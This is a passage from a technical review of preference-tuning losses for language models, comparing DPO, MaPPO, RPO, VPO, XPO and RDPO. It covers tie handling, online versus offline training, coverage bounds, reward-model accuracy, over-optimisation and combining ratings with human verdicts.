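| Geometric DPO | never | never | no update |
| IPO | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| RPO and cardinal DPO | 0.2 | 2.94 | 0 |
| REBEL, in each round | 0.2 | 2.94 | 0 |
| Conservative DPO, one label per pair | 0.2 | 2.94 | 0 |
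| InfoNCA and NCA | 0.2 | 2.94 | 0 |
| QRPO, best and worst of eight | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0 |

Geometric DPO makes no update on a tie, which is different from setting a target of zero. If training on other pairs has shifted the odds between two equally good answers away from the reference model's, a loss with a target of zero moves them back, whereas Geometric DPO leaves them unchanged.

The targets of 0.2 and 2.94 depend on the scale of the scores. If a reward model's scores are all twice as large, these targets double unless an engineer halves $\eta$ or doubles $\alpha$, while the targets of IPO and QRPO stay the same. The "Never" in the table also matters less in practice, because training ends after a few passes through the data. With the logarithmic offset, for instance, the push on the near-tie has dropped to 0.05 by a margin of 1.3, whereas DPO's push drops that far only at a margin of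 2.9.

### Comparisons with equal tuning

Teams that propose a loss usually report that it beats the alternatives. Sun, Zhang and colleagues were also testing their own loss, but their comparison is more controlled than most. They treated the scores of a 340-billion-parameter reward model as correct, and used that model to rank the training answers, calculate the reward gaps and grade the results. They trained versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. For each of 120,000 prompts, they used the highest-scoring sample as the chosen answer and a random one as the rejected answer. They tuned each method separately and reported its best setting. The table shows how often the trained model beat its starting point.

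| Loss | Uses gap sizes | 8B, chat prompts | 8B, AlpacaEval | 70B, chat prompts | 70B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | no | 70.5% | 71.6% | 81.7% | 82.2% |
| SimPO | no | 71.6% | 72.0% | 79.6% | 77.0% |
| KTO | no | 65.8% | 62.8% | 68.9% | 68.2% |
| RPO, KL distance | yes | 69.1% | 72.8% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| RPO, squared distance | yes | 63.3% | 62.8% | 72.1% | 73.7% |

DPO, SimPO and RPO with the KL distance performed about equally at 8 billion parameters, where the figures are averages of three runs with margins of error of one or two points. The 70-billion-parameter figures come from single runs and, if anything, favour DPO. Training on four answers per prompt instead of two made no clear difference, contrary to what Chen and colleagues found. The title of *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) reflects a general suspicion that these methods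 differ little, although KTO and squared RPO did fall behind here.

The weak result for squared RPO is hard to reconcile with the success of cardinal DPO, which is the same loss. Whitfill and Slocum found that it raised average reward by 50% more than DPO did. In this comparison, the 8-billion-parameter model gained about a quarter less from it than from DPO on the chat prompts. The two experiments used different models, prompts and reward scales, any of which could explain the difference. The reward scale is a likely cause, because the initial push of the squared loss grows in proportion to the gap. A pair with a gap of 10 starts with more than three times the push of the clear pair, whereas under the KL distance the two start almost level (0.50 and 0.45). With the squared loss, a few extreme scores can therefore dominate a batch. REBEL has the same squared form and beat DPO in both of its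 language tests, but in those tests the current model had written the answers in each round.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues also give a reason to distrust small differences on MT-Bench. When they trained on two different sets of prompts, the reward model's scores rose steadily and differed clearly between the sets, while MT-Bench scores fluctuated too much to show either the rise or the difference. InfoNCA's lead of 0.29 over DPO on MT-Bench therefore needs support from other measures, and they support it only partly. Human judges preferred InfoNCA's answers to DPO's 56.9% of the time, but they also preferred plain DPO 58.1% of the time when it trained on the best answer paired with each of the other three.

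Sun, Zhang and colleagues still recommend RPO with the KL distance for offline training. Their table gives little reason to prefer it to DPO, even though the conditions were close to ideal for RPO. The reward gaps contained no error, because the same reward model was used to compute them and to evaluate the results.

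## What changes when the model generates its own training answers?

When a model trains on a fixed dataset, its own answers drift away from those in the dataset. After DPO, the model had almost no chance of producing the chosen printer answer, so that answer's score of 0.95 did not measure the quality of the model's current output. The answers that became more likely had not been scored or judged. Online and iterative training collect new answers from the current model, as MaPPO does in its three rounds.

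### Answers that the data leave out

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, give a small example. A prompt has three answers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference model gives them probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%. The dataset holds one comparison, which $a$ won against $b$, so the DPO loss is

$$\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi(a)}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

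This loss is zero whenever $b$ has zero probability and $a$ has nonzero probability. A model that writes $a$ half the time and $c$ the other half therefore fits the data perfectly, but its average reward is 0.5, down from 0.675 before training. MaPPO's loss is also zero for this model if the reward gap is positive.

More pairs would help only if $c$ appears in them. A few dozen pairs from this reference model would almost certainly include it. If $c$ had a probability of one in a million, 60,000 pairs would probably miss it.

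Coverage measures how well the distribution behind the data reaches the answers that another policy would write. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, take the reference model as that distribution and measure coverage by the largest ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. Global coverage limits this ratio for every policy, while local coverage limits it only for policies within some KL divergence of the reference model. With $C$ for the limit and $\varepsilon$ for the mean squared error of the learned reward on reference answers, they prove that the shortfall from the optimum is at most of the order of

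$$C_{\mathrm{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\ \text{ for DPO},\qquad C_{\mathrm{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\ \text{ for two-stage RLHF}.$$

RLHF needs only local coverage because its penalty applies to answers that the tuned model writes. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, the optimal policy's divergence from the reference model cannot exceed $2R/\beta$, whereas DPO has no such limit.

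Their counterexample has two equally good answers, each with a reference probability of 50%, and a third that the reference model never writes. Suppose DPO's implicit reward is too low by only 0.01 on each of the first two. At $\beta=0.1$, this multiplies both probabilities by $e^{-0.1}$, and the missing 9.5% goes to the third answer. The divergence from the reference model is then infinite. A real language model gives every text some probability, but even if the third answer had a reference probability of $e^{-100}$, the divergence would still be about 9.

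The theorem shows a separation between the two methods but doesn't predict how much they will differ in practice. At $\beta=0.1$ and $R=1$, the local condition still allows policies with a divergence of 20. Such a policy could put all its probability on an answer whose initial probability was one in 485 million, so $C_{\mathrm{local}}$ can also be enormous.

Probability can also shift to answers outside the data that are better than those in it. Song and colleagues illustrate this with a model that, like the restricted one in the comparison of DPO with two-stage training, always scores one answer halfway between the other two. Suppose the data compare only the middle answer with the worst one. Raising the middle answer's score above the worst answer's also raises the best answer's score. If all three answers start at 33% and their scores become 2, 0 and −2, from best to worst, the best answer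 rises to 87% and the chosen middle answer falls to 12%. This likelihood displacement is an improvement, but only because the model's structure happens to match the true rewards.

Song and colleagues propose hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) to limit the harmful cases. It keeps the DPO loss on fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from answers the current model generates during training, which need no labels. The table shows results for Reddit summaries, with win rates based on GPT-4's judgements.

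| Model size | Win rate: DPO | Win rate: HyPO | KL divergence: DPO | KL divergence: HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 | 49.0 |

HyPO improved on DPO without any new preference labels, so part of the benefit of online training comes from controlling the model's own output. It still had a lower win rate than PPO, which also scores the answers the model generates.

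Direct comparisons of online and offline training also favour online training. Song and colleagues cite experiments by Tang and colleagues, who repeatedly found that online methods performed better. After testing several other explanations, Tang and colleagues attributed the advantage to sampling from the current model. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* later reported that DPO did much better with regularly refreshed answers than with fixed ones, on both mathematics and open-ended instructions.

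### Value-incentivised preference optimisation

Sampling from the current model mostly yields answers that it already considers likely. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, go further and change how the method treats answers that nobody has compared. Many reward functions can fit the same comparisons almost equally well while disagreeing about those answers. Value-incentivised preference optimisation (VPO) chooses among these functions according to how well the best policy would do under each:

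$$J^*(r)=\max_\pi\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big\}.$$

This is the optimal value of the usual RLHF objective, averaged over prompts. With $\ell(r)$ for minus the log-likelihood of all the comparisons, VPO minimises

$$\ell(r)-s\,\alpha\,J^*(r).$$

The constant $\alpha>0$ sets the strength of the extra term. The sign $s$ is $+1$ in online training, where VPO favors rewards that yield a high value, and $-1$ in offline training, where it avoids them.

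Adding one to every reward leaves $\ell$ unchanged but raises $J^*$ by one, so repeated shifts could lower the online objective without limit. To prevent this, Cen and colleagues require rewards to average zero over prompts and answers drawn from a fixed calibration policy $\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}$.

This requirement also makes $J^*$ easy to compute. Let $\pi_r$ be the optimal policy for reward $r$. As in the derivation of DPO, each answer's reward exceeds its implicit reward under $\pi_r$ by the same amount, $\beta\log Z(x)$. $J^*$ is the average of this difference over answers from $\pi_r$, so averaging over answers from $\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}$ gives the same result. The rewards then contribute zero, which leaves

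$$J^*(r)=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Some intermediate lines in the paper omit the $\beta$ before $\log Z$, but the final expression is correct. The formula holds for the three-answer table used to derive DPO. With the reference model as $\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}$, calibration subtracts the average reward of 0.5, which lowers $\log Z$ from 0.77 to 0.27. The average log-ratio over reference answers is −0.27.

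Replacing $\pi_r$ with the trainable model gives a loss that needs no separate reward model. With $m_i$ for the margin of pair $i$,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{VPO}}=-\sum_i\log\sigma(m_i)+s\,\alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The first term is DPO. The second pushes calibration answers down in online training and up in offline training.

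### Optimism online, pessimism offline

If $\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}$ is the reference model, $J^*$ equals $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$, which is $\beta$ times the average fall in the log-probability of reference answers. Online VPO encourages this fall by design, while other methods are meant to prevent it. It moves probability towards answers that the comparisons have not ruled out, so that the next round can test them. Testing can find good answers, and the next update lowers the probability of any that turn out to be bad.

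Offline training has no next round to correct a hopeful guess, so VPO reverses the sign. Cen and colleagues show that the offline policy solves

$$\max_\pi\min_r\left\{J(r,\pi)+\frac{1}{\alpha}\ell(r)\right\},$$

where $J(r,\pi)$ is the expected reward of $\pi$ minus its KL penalty. The policy does as well as it can under the least favourable reward function that still fits the comparisons reasonably well.

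For rewards that are linear in fixed features, Cen and colleagues prove that regret, the total shortfall from the optimum over $T$ online rounds, grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. Their bound also contains the factor $e^{2B+B/\beta}$, where $B$ limits the size of the reward parameters. This factor is about 163,000 when $B=1$ and $\beta=0.1$.

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) presents XPO, a method that avoids the exponential dependence on $1/\beta$. XPO adds nearly the same optimistic term to DPO, with the reference model as the calibration policy. In each round, the current model writes one answer and the reference model writes the other. Training then lowers the log-probability of the reference model's answers while fitting all the comparisons.

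They also prove that ordinary online DPO can fail without such a term. In a problem with only two answers, where the good one is very unlikely under the reference model, online DPO may stay at least 1/8 below the optimum for $\tfrac12e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds. This is about six rounds at $\beta = 0.05$ and about 134,000 at $\beta = 0.01$. The result requires $\beta$ below about 0.087, so the need for deliberate exploration is much clearer when $\beta$ is very small than at DPO's default of 0.1.

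XPO's guarantee depends on how well the best possible sampling distribution covers the candidate policies, even if the reference model covers them badly. It assumes the candidates include the optimal policy, their log-ratios to the reference model are bounded, and training finds the exact minimum of a loss that is generally not convex. The bound grows exponentially with the reward range, as do other bounds based on Bradley-Terry comparisons.

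The experiments only modestly support exploration. The table compares each method with iterative DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length. The two comparisons used different base models, so only neighbouring columns are comparable.

| Round | DPO | VPO | DPO | XPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5 | 22.5 | 23.3 | 22.1 |
| 2 | 22.1 | 21.8 | 23.7 | 24.7 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 27.3 | 29.4 |

VPO led only in the first round, and the DPO figures used for comparison came from another team's runs. XPO's final win rate was two points higher than iterative DPO's, but Xie and colleagues warn that a different random seed can change win rates by three or four points. Accuracy on school mathematics stayed at 76.0% with XPO but ended at 72.9% with iterative DPO.

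Choosing the best and worst of eight answers, as MaPPO does, is a simple form of exploration. Another team trained a DPO model this way, using four times as many generated answers as XPO. It scored 31.7 on AlpacaEval, above XPO, but 23.1 on Arena-Hard, below XPO's 27.2.

Cen and colleagues tested pessimistic VPO offline by training three models on multiple-choice science questions, pairing the correct option with each incorrect one. VPO was more accurate than DPO and IPO on all three models. DPO's accuracy dropped sharply after 1,000 steps, while VPO's held steady.

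### VPO as a MAP estimate

Cen and colleagues call VPO reward-biased maximum likelihood, but it also has a straightforward MAP reading. Minimising $\ell(r)-s\alpha J^*(r)$ is the same as maximising

$$e^{-\ell(r)}\times e^{s\alpha J^*(r)}.$$

The first factor is the likelihood of the comparisons. The second can serve as a prior on reward functions because it depends on $r$ but not on which answer won, and because it appears only once for the whole dataset. MaPPO's factor meets neither condition.

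The offline prior behaves as a prior should. With a finite set of answers and the reference model as $\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}$, it has a finite integral and peaks where all answers to a prompt have equal reward, so the prior alone would leave the model unchanged. Suppose there are two answers, each with a reference probability of 50%, and $\beta=1$. Then

$$e^{-\alpha J^*}\propto\big[\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)\big]^{\alpha/2},$$

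which has the same effect as $\alpha$ imaginary comparisons split evenly between the two. With $\alpha=1$, one real win gives an estimated win rate of 75% and a margin of 1.10, where DPO would give infinity.

The optimistic prior is harder to defend as a belief because it grows without limit as the rewards become more extreme. It therefore has no finite integral, and the posterior has no maximum unless something else bounds the rewards. The theorems for VPO and XPO assume such a bound.

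For their offline guarantee, Cen and colleagues set $\alpha=\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ comparisons, so the prior changes with the size of the dataset. In the two-answer case, it amounts to 10 imaginary comparisons for 100 real ones and 100 for 10,000, but the real comparisons still outweigh it as $N$ grows. The prior also depends on the verdicts if the calibration answers are the *chosen* answers, an option Cen and colleagues mention.

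VPO's prior also contains no external scores. It makes reward estimates for untested answers more optimistic or pessimistic in general, so it could not distinguish a near-tie from a clear win before the answers are compared.

### The supervised term as a form of pessimism

When offline VPO uses the chosen answers for calibration, its loss is the DPO loss plus a supervised fine-tuning loss on those answers. The Nemotron developers used this combination, and it prevented the drop in refusals in the experiment by Razin and colleagues. Liu and colleagues derive the same loss from a worst-case argument and prove a guarantee for it.

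They start with a policy that maximises its KL-penalised reward, measured relative to a baseline policy, while an imaginary adversary picks the reward function. The adversary wants that reward to be low but pays for fitting the comparisons badly. If the policy and the adversary can swap the order of their choices without changing the result, the policy's problem has the closed form from DPO. Substituting it leaves

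$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

When the baseline is the distribution of chosen answers, the second term is the supervised loss. In the opening example, this loss falls as $\pi(a)$ rises, so the solution puts all the probability on $a$ and none on the untested answer $c$.

The guarantee compares the trained model with any policy that the data cover well, and the shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. The data need not cover every policy. However, swapping the order requires a compact set of reward functions with a property close to convexity. Linear reward models can satisfy this, but a neural network with a fixed architecture generally does not, so the proof is more useful for explaining the supervised term than for guaranteeing the result of a particular training run.

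Liu and colleagues tested the loss on two models of about seven billion parameters. Chosen answers kept clearly higher log-probabilities under this loss than under DPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting models beat DPO's in 56% and 54% of comparisons, but with 150 prompts each, the standard error is about four points. On length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0, the gains were 2.1 points for one model and 0.15 for the other.

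### Starting from imperfect reward models

External scores can also guide which answers people compare, without entering the loss. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers a developer who has several reward models of unknown quality and wants to use fewer human judgements. These reward models might come from another language or task, or measure how closely a summary resembles an expert's.

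Each reward model implies an optimal policy, which can supply answers for people to judge. Huang and colleagues prove that a policy with a small shortfall from the optimum also covers the optimum well. For rewards between 0 and $R$, the coverage coefficient, which is the average of $\pi^*/\pi$ over the optimal policy's answers, is at most

$$1+\kappa\big(e^{2R/\beta}\big)\,\frac{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)}{\beta},\qquad \kappa(z)=\frac{(z-1)^2}{z-1-\log z}.$$

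The KL penalty makes this possible, because without it two policies could receive almost the same reward while generating entirely different answers. With $R=1$ and a shortfall of 0.01, the bound is 1.09 at $\beta=1$, which is nearly perfect coverage, but about 48 million at $\beta=0.1$. The principle is therefore provably useful only when the penalty is fairly strong.

Huang and colleagues' method, transfer policy optimisation, draws answers from whichever available policy seems best. One candidate is trained offline on the comparisons collected so far, so the method can stop relying on the borrowed reward models once its own data are better. The practical version chooses a policy by its win rate against the model being trained, which is easier to estimate than expected reward. It works with DPO, IPO or XPO. Huang and colleagues report that it helped T5 models learn to summarise.

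This arrangement avoids MaPPO's double counting. The imperfect scores decide where to look, and human verdicts decide which answer is better.

### When reinforcement learning can use the scores directly

MaPPO requires a reward model that can score any new answer. With such a model, a developer could train on the scores without forming pairs at all. Leaving out the KL penalty, the basic policy gradient is

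$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $b$ is a baseline, often the average score of several answers to the same prompt. Answers above the baseline become more probable, and answers below it less probable. PPO adds further machinery, but Song and colleagues cite evidence that simpler versions of this method also work well for language models.

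The table compares the first push on each answer when the model samples only two, leaving out learning rates and $\beta$.

| Scores | Policy gradient (up, down) | DPO (up, down) | MaPPO (up, down) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.91 | 0.02, 0.02 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.02 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.45 |

MaPPO's downward push on the worse answer matches the policy gradient's, but its upward push on the better answer does not depend on the difference in their rewards. The policy gradient reduces both pushes when the rewards are nearly equal, without any prior or special coefficient. It can also use all eight sampled answers, whereas MaPPO discards six after scoring them.

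Some reinforcement learning methods discard the size of the gap. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), for example, subtracts the average score of the sampled answers and divides by their standard deviation. With two answers, this gives pushes of $+1$ and $-1$ in both rows of the table. With eight answers, it keeps the relative spacing of the scores but loses their overall spread, so eight nearly tied answers can have as much influence as eight very different ones.

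Pairwise losses are most useful when people or a judge model supply comparisons without scores. VPO and XPO need only these comparisons. Reinforcement learning would first have to train a reward model on them, which introduces errors.

They can also be simpler to run, because a team can generate answers in bulk, reuse them for many updates and train without a value network, the extra model that PPO uses to predict rewards. The loss in performance need not be large if a recent version of the model generated the answers. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, online DPO performed about as well as GRPO, even when the model generating the answers was updated only periodically.

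Current practice includes both preference tuning and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and the September 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook still lists both. In a checkable task such as a mathematics problem, a program can score every attempt, so preference pairs add little information. The case for MaPPO is strongest where a learned reward model can score style or helpfulness but a full reinforcement learning run is too costly or difficult to manage.

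## What happens when the reward estimate is wrong?

A learned reward model makes mistakes, and a loss built on the differences between its scores passes those mistakes on to the language model. How much harm they do depends partly on where the scores come from.

A reward model trained on the same comparisons as the language model can smooth the evidence in them, though it adds no new evidence. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) point out that such a model gives every answer a finite score, so a language model trained to match the differences between these scores avoids DPO's infinite margins. They also cite studies in which separate reward models generalised better than DPO's implicit reward.

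New evidence has to come from other comparisons or from direct ratings, which have their own biases. GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback are a common choice, but in the usual paired version of that dataset, the ratings and the win-or-lose labels come from the same source. The ratings therefore add the size of the gap between two answers, but no independent evidence about which is better.

### How accurate are reward models?

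*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, a model has to score the one correct answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing gets 25%. The table shows the average over all six subjects and the scores for three of them.

| Reward model | Average | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
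| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 84.1 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit (Llama-3.1-70B) | 80.5 | 48.8 | 71.6 | 90.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a judge | 79.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 81.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3-4B) | 75.5 | 46.3 | 73.2 | 67.4 |

The first row shows the best average in the June 2025 results. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) still used the benchmark a year later. The best model scored 66.3% on precise instructions. If its errors against the three wrong answers were independent, that score would mean it orders about 87% of single pairs correctly.

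The ties column matters most for a method that uses gaps between scores. Its questions each have several correct answers, such as the colours of the rainbow. A model does well if it ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Ordinary accuracy does not measure whether a scorer gives two correct printer answers nearly equal scores. The two Skywork models differ by less than nine points on average but by almost fourteen on ties.

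A high benchmark score also does not guarantee good results from training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues report that their newer benchmark predicts performance well when a system picks the best of several answers. It predicts the results of reinforcement learning less reliably, because performance could drop sharply when the reward model and the language model came from different model families.

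### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means training keeps raising the estimated reward after real quality has stopped improving or begun to fall. In DPO, the estimate is the implicit reward. Fisch and colleagues show how it can be wrong in a bag-of-words model, which gives each word a score and ignores word order.

Suppose the vocabulary is *a*, *b* and *c*, all equally likely at first, and that the answer *a a b c* beat *a b c c*. The winner has one more *a* and one fewer *c*, so DPO raises the score of *a* and lowers the score of *c* by the same amount. The winner's probability rises slightly, from 1.2% to 1.5%, and then falls sharply. Once the score of *a* has risen by 3, the winner's probability is 0.01%, while *a a a a*, which appeared in no comparison, has 82%. At $\beta=0.1$ the margin is still only 0.6, so the DPO loss is still well above zero.

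A finite target stops this slide early if the target is right. With a target margin of 0.2, training on this pair would end with the winner at 1.0% and *a a a a* at 20%. If a faulty scorer gave a gap of 2.94 for the same two answers, the model would collapse long before it reached the target.

### The same scores, different gaps

MaPPO's experiments use the logistic function, which is only one way to bring raw scores between 0 and 1, while the online algorithm in Lan and colleagues' paper simply subtracts one score from the other. In the table, two answers have raw scores of 3 and 1, which gives the higher-scoring answer an 88% chance of winning under the Bradley-Terry model.

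| Conversion | MaPPO's coefficient |
|---|---|
| Logistic function | 0.22 |
| Logistic function after doubling the scores | 0.12 |
| Logistic function after centring the scores on zero | 0.46 |
| Dividing a range of −10 to 10 evenly | 0.10 |
| Setting the best answer to this prompt to 1 and the worst to 0 | 1.00 |
| None | 2.00 |

The last conversion before "None" makes MaPPO identical to DPO whenever training uses the best and worst answers. With no conversion, the loss pushes the rejected answer down twice as hard as it pushes the chosen one up. This is a serious risk because a fixed coefficient of only 1.05 led to unreadable text in the *DPO-Shift* experiments.

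Scale errors affect regression losses too. Doubling every correct score keeps the answers in the correct order, but the squared error in the gap is 0.04 for a near-tie with a true gap of 0.2 and 8.6 for a clear pair with a true gap of 2.94. Halving RPO's $\eta$ corrects both errors.

### When the verdict and the scores disagree

When humans label the preferences, MaPPO's reward gap can be negative. If a person prefers an answer that the reward model scores 0.3 lower than its rival, MaPPO's loss becomes $-\log\sigma(\hat r_w+0.3\,\hat r_l)$, which falls when *either* answer becomes more likely. The table shows how strongly each method initially pushes each answer's likelihood up or down, omitting $\beta$ and using a gap of −0.3 on each method's own scale.

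| Loss | Answer the person chose | Answer the person rejected |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| MaPPO | +0.50 | +0.15 |
| MaPPO with negative gaps set to zero | +0.50 | 0 |
| Offset DPO, offset equal to the gap | +0.43 | −0.43 |
| RPO with the KL distance | −0.07 | +0.07 |
| Squared regression (cardinal DPO) | −0.30 | +0.30 |

Raising both answers is hard to defend. Either the person or the scorer may be right about which answer is better, but neither judgement is a reason to boost the rejected answer for scoring higher than expected. Clipping the gap at zero removes this boost. RPO and the regression follow the scorer's ordering and ignore the person's, while offset DPO follows the person's ordering slightly less strongly.

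Such conflicts are common even with a perfect scorer. When one answer wins 55% of comparisons, 45% of single verdicts contradict the true order. Most of these conflicts do little harm in MaPPO because near-ties have small gaps. At a gap of −0.04, the unwanted upward push is only 0.02. A pair with a large negative gap is more worrying and is worth having someone read before training on it.

### When length counts as quality

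Random errors in the scores partly cancel over thousands of pairs, but a bias does not. Many reward models give longer answers higher scores. Fisch and colleagues used a reward model to relabel pairs of Reddit summaries, and the longer summary got the preferred label in 61% of them.

Choosing the best and worst of eight answers, as MaPPO does, magnifies a bias of this kind. Suppose length accounts for a fifth of the variation in scores among a model's answers to a prompt, and that length and real quality vary independently and follow normal distributions. The higher-scoring answer in a random pair is then longer by half a standard deviation on average, compared with 1.27 standard deviations when the pair is the best and worst of eight.

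Bias in the scorer affects a gap-based loss twice, because it helps determine both which answer is preferred and by how much. Suppose a biased scorer gives two equally good answers raw scores of 1 and 0 based only on length. At the start of training, DPO pushes the longer answer up and the shorter one down with a weight of 0.5 each. MaPPO pushes the longer answer up with the same weight but the shorter one down with a weight of only 0.12, which limits some of the damage. RPO trains towards a margin of 1, although the correct margin is zero.

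### Combining ratings with verdicts

*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* treats the reliability of the scores as something an engineer has to set. Its main method, ratings DPO (RDPO), starts from the RLHF objective but adds a rating $\hat r$ to the reward $r$ that the comparisons reveal. The optimal policy is then

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}+\frac{\hat r(x,y)}{\beta_1}\right).$$

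A small $\beta_1$ expresses high trust in the ratings. Solving for $r$ and substituting it into the Bradley-Terry likelihood gives

$$-\log\sigma\left(m-\frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\Delta\right).$$

This is offset DPO with an offset proportional to the rating gap. The derivation requires a rating gap for every pair but no assumption about how rating errors are distributed. A variant called RIPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one and trains the margin towards $(\beta/\beta_1)\Delta+\tfrac12$.

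If the ratings are exact, $r$ and $\hat r$ are the same reward and RDPO counts it twice. It then reaches the same policy as ordinary RLHF with a smaller regularisation constant, $\beta\beta_1/(\beta+\beta_1)$. At $\beta=0.1$, that constant is 0.05 when $\beta_1=1/10$ and 0.02 when $\beta_1=1/40$. Trusting the ratings more therefore also weakens the regularisation toward the reference model, so a comparison with DPO at $\beta=0.1$ mixes the effect of the ratings with that of weaker regularisation.

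The other main method, ML-RDPO, treats the rating gap as a noisy measurement of the true gap, with Gaussian errors of variance $V$:

$$-\log\sigma(m)+\frac{(\Delta-m)^2}{2V}.$$

This has the same form as the Gaussian prior on the margin in the earlier MAP examples. For the disputed pair above, with a gap of −0.3, the best margin is 0.16 at $V=1$, slightly in favour of the person's choice, and −0.24 at $V=0.1$, in favour of the scorer's. Because the two terms are separate, the second can be left out for pairs without ratings. In one test with a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, ML-RDPO did better than DPO even when only half the pairs had ratings.

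ML-RDPO assumes that, for a given pair of answers, the verdict and the error in the rating are independent. UltraFeedback violates this assumption if its labels only record which rating is higher.

The experiments used Llama, Mistral and Zephyr models of seven or eight billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback, and compared their answers with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. RDPO ranked first among the methods in three of the six comparisons and second or third in the rest. Averaged over the models, RDPO and ML-RDPO both beat MaPPO, RPO, DPO and regression on the ratings alone. A search on Zephyr showed that the level of trust placed in the ratings had a large effect.

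| RDPO: $\beta_1$ | Win rate | ML-RDPO: $V$ | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7% | 1 | 2.4% |
| 1/10 | 23.4% | 1/10 | 17.7% |
| 1/40 | 17.8% | 1/50 | 19.1% |
| 1/100 | 16.0% | 1/100 | 23.5% |
| 1/125 | 15.2% | 1/200 | 19.6% |

The untrained model scored 15.1%. The appendix describes these scores as win rates against that same model, but a model compared with itself should score about 50%, so the opponent was presumably GPT-4. RDPO was no better than the untrained model at the highest level of trust in the ratings, and worse at the lowest. The standard errors are at most 1.5 points, so the peak between these extremes is probably real.

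The search also weakens the comparison with MaPPO. RDPO and ML-RDPO were each tuned over five settings on Zephyr using AlpacaEval, but the paper describes no similar search for MaPPO at this size. At the best value of $V$, 1/100, a verdict can move a pair's best margin by at most 0.01. ML-RDPO then has almost the same target as regression on the ratings, but the experiments used a learning rate ten times lower for that regression. ML-RDPO's advantage over it therefore probably comes more from optimisation than from the verdicts.

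In the robustness experiments, the two ratings were swapped in 10% or 30% of pairs, or Gaussian noise was added to them. RDPO deteriorated quickly under swaps at $\beta_1=1/40$ but hardly at all at $\beta_1=1/10$. Noise had a similar effect.

### At most twice the smaller error

The paper's main theorem concerns the squared error in reward gaps, averaged over pairs like those in the dataset. Let $E_c$ be the error of a reward learned from comparisons and $E_r$ the error of the ratings. RDPO's combined reward puts a weight $a=\beta/(\beta+\beta_1)$ on the ratings, and its error is at most

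$$2\big[(1-a)^2E_c+a^2E_r\big].$$

The smallest value of this bound comes from $\beta_1=\beta E_r/E_c$, which gives

$$\frac{2E_cE_r}{E_c+E_r}\le 2\min(E_c,E_r).$$

For example, let $E_c=0.4$ and $E_r=0.1$. The right setting at $\beta=0.1$ is $\beta_1=1/40$, and the bound is 0.16. This is much lower than the 0.4 from the comparisons alone, but higher than the 0.1 from the ratings alone. In general, the bound is the harmonic mean of the two errors, which is never below the smaller one. The theorem therefore ensures that combining the sources is better than relying on the worse one, but it doesn't show that combining them is better than using the better one alone. If the errors were uncorrelated, the factor of 2 would disappear and the combined error would be 0.08, which is lower than either source gives alone.

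The guarantee holds only if the engineer knows the ratio of the errors. Suppose the engineer sets $\beta_1=1/40$, believing that $E_r=0.1$, when it is really 1.6. The bound rises to 2.08, five times the error of the comparisons alone. With the correct setting, it would have been 0.64.

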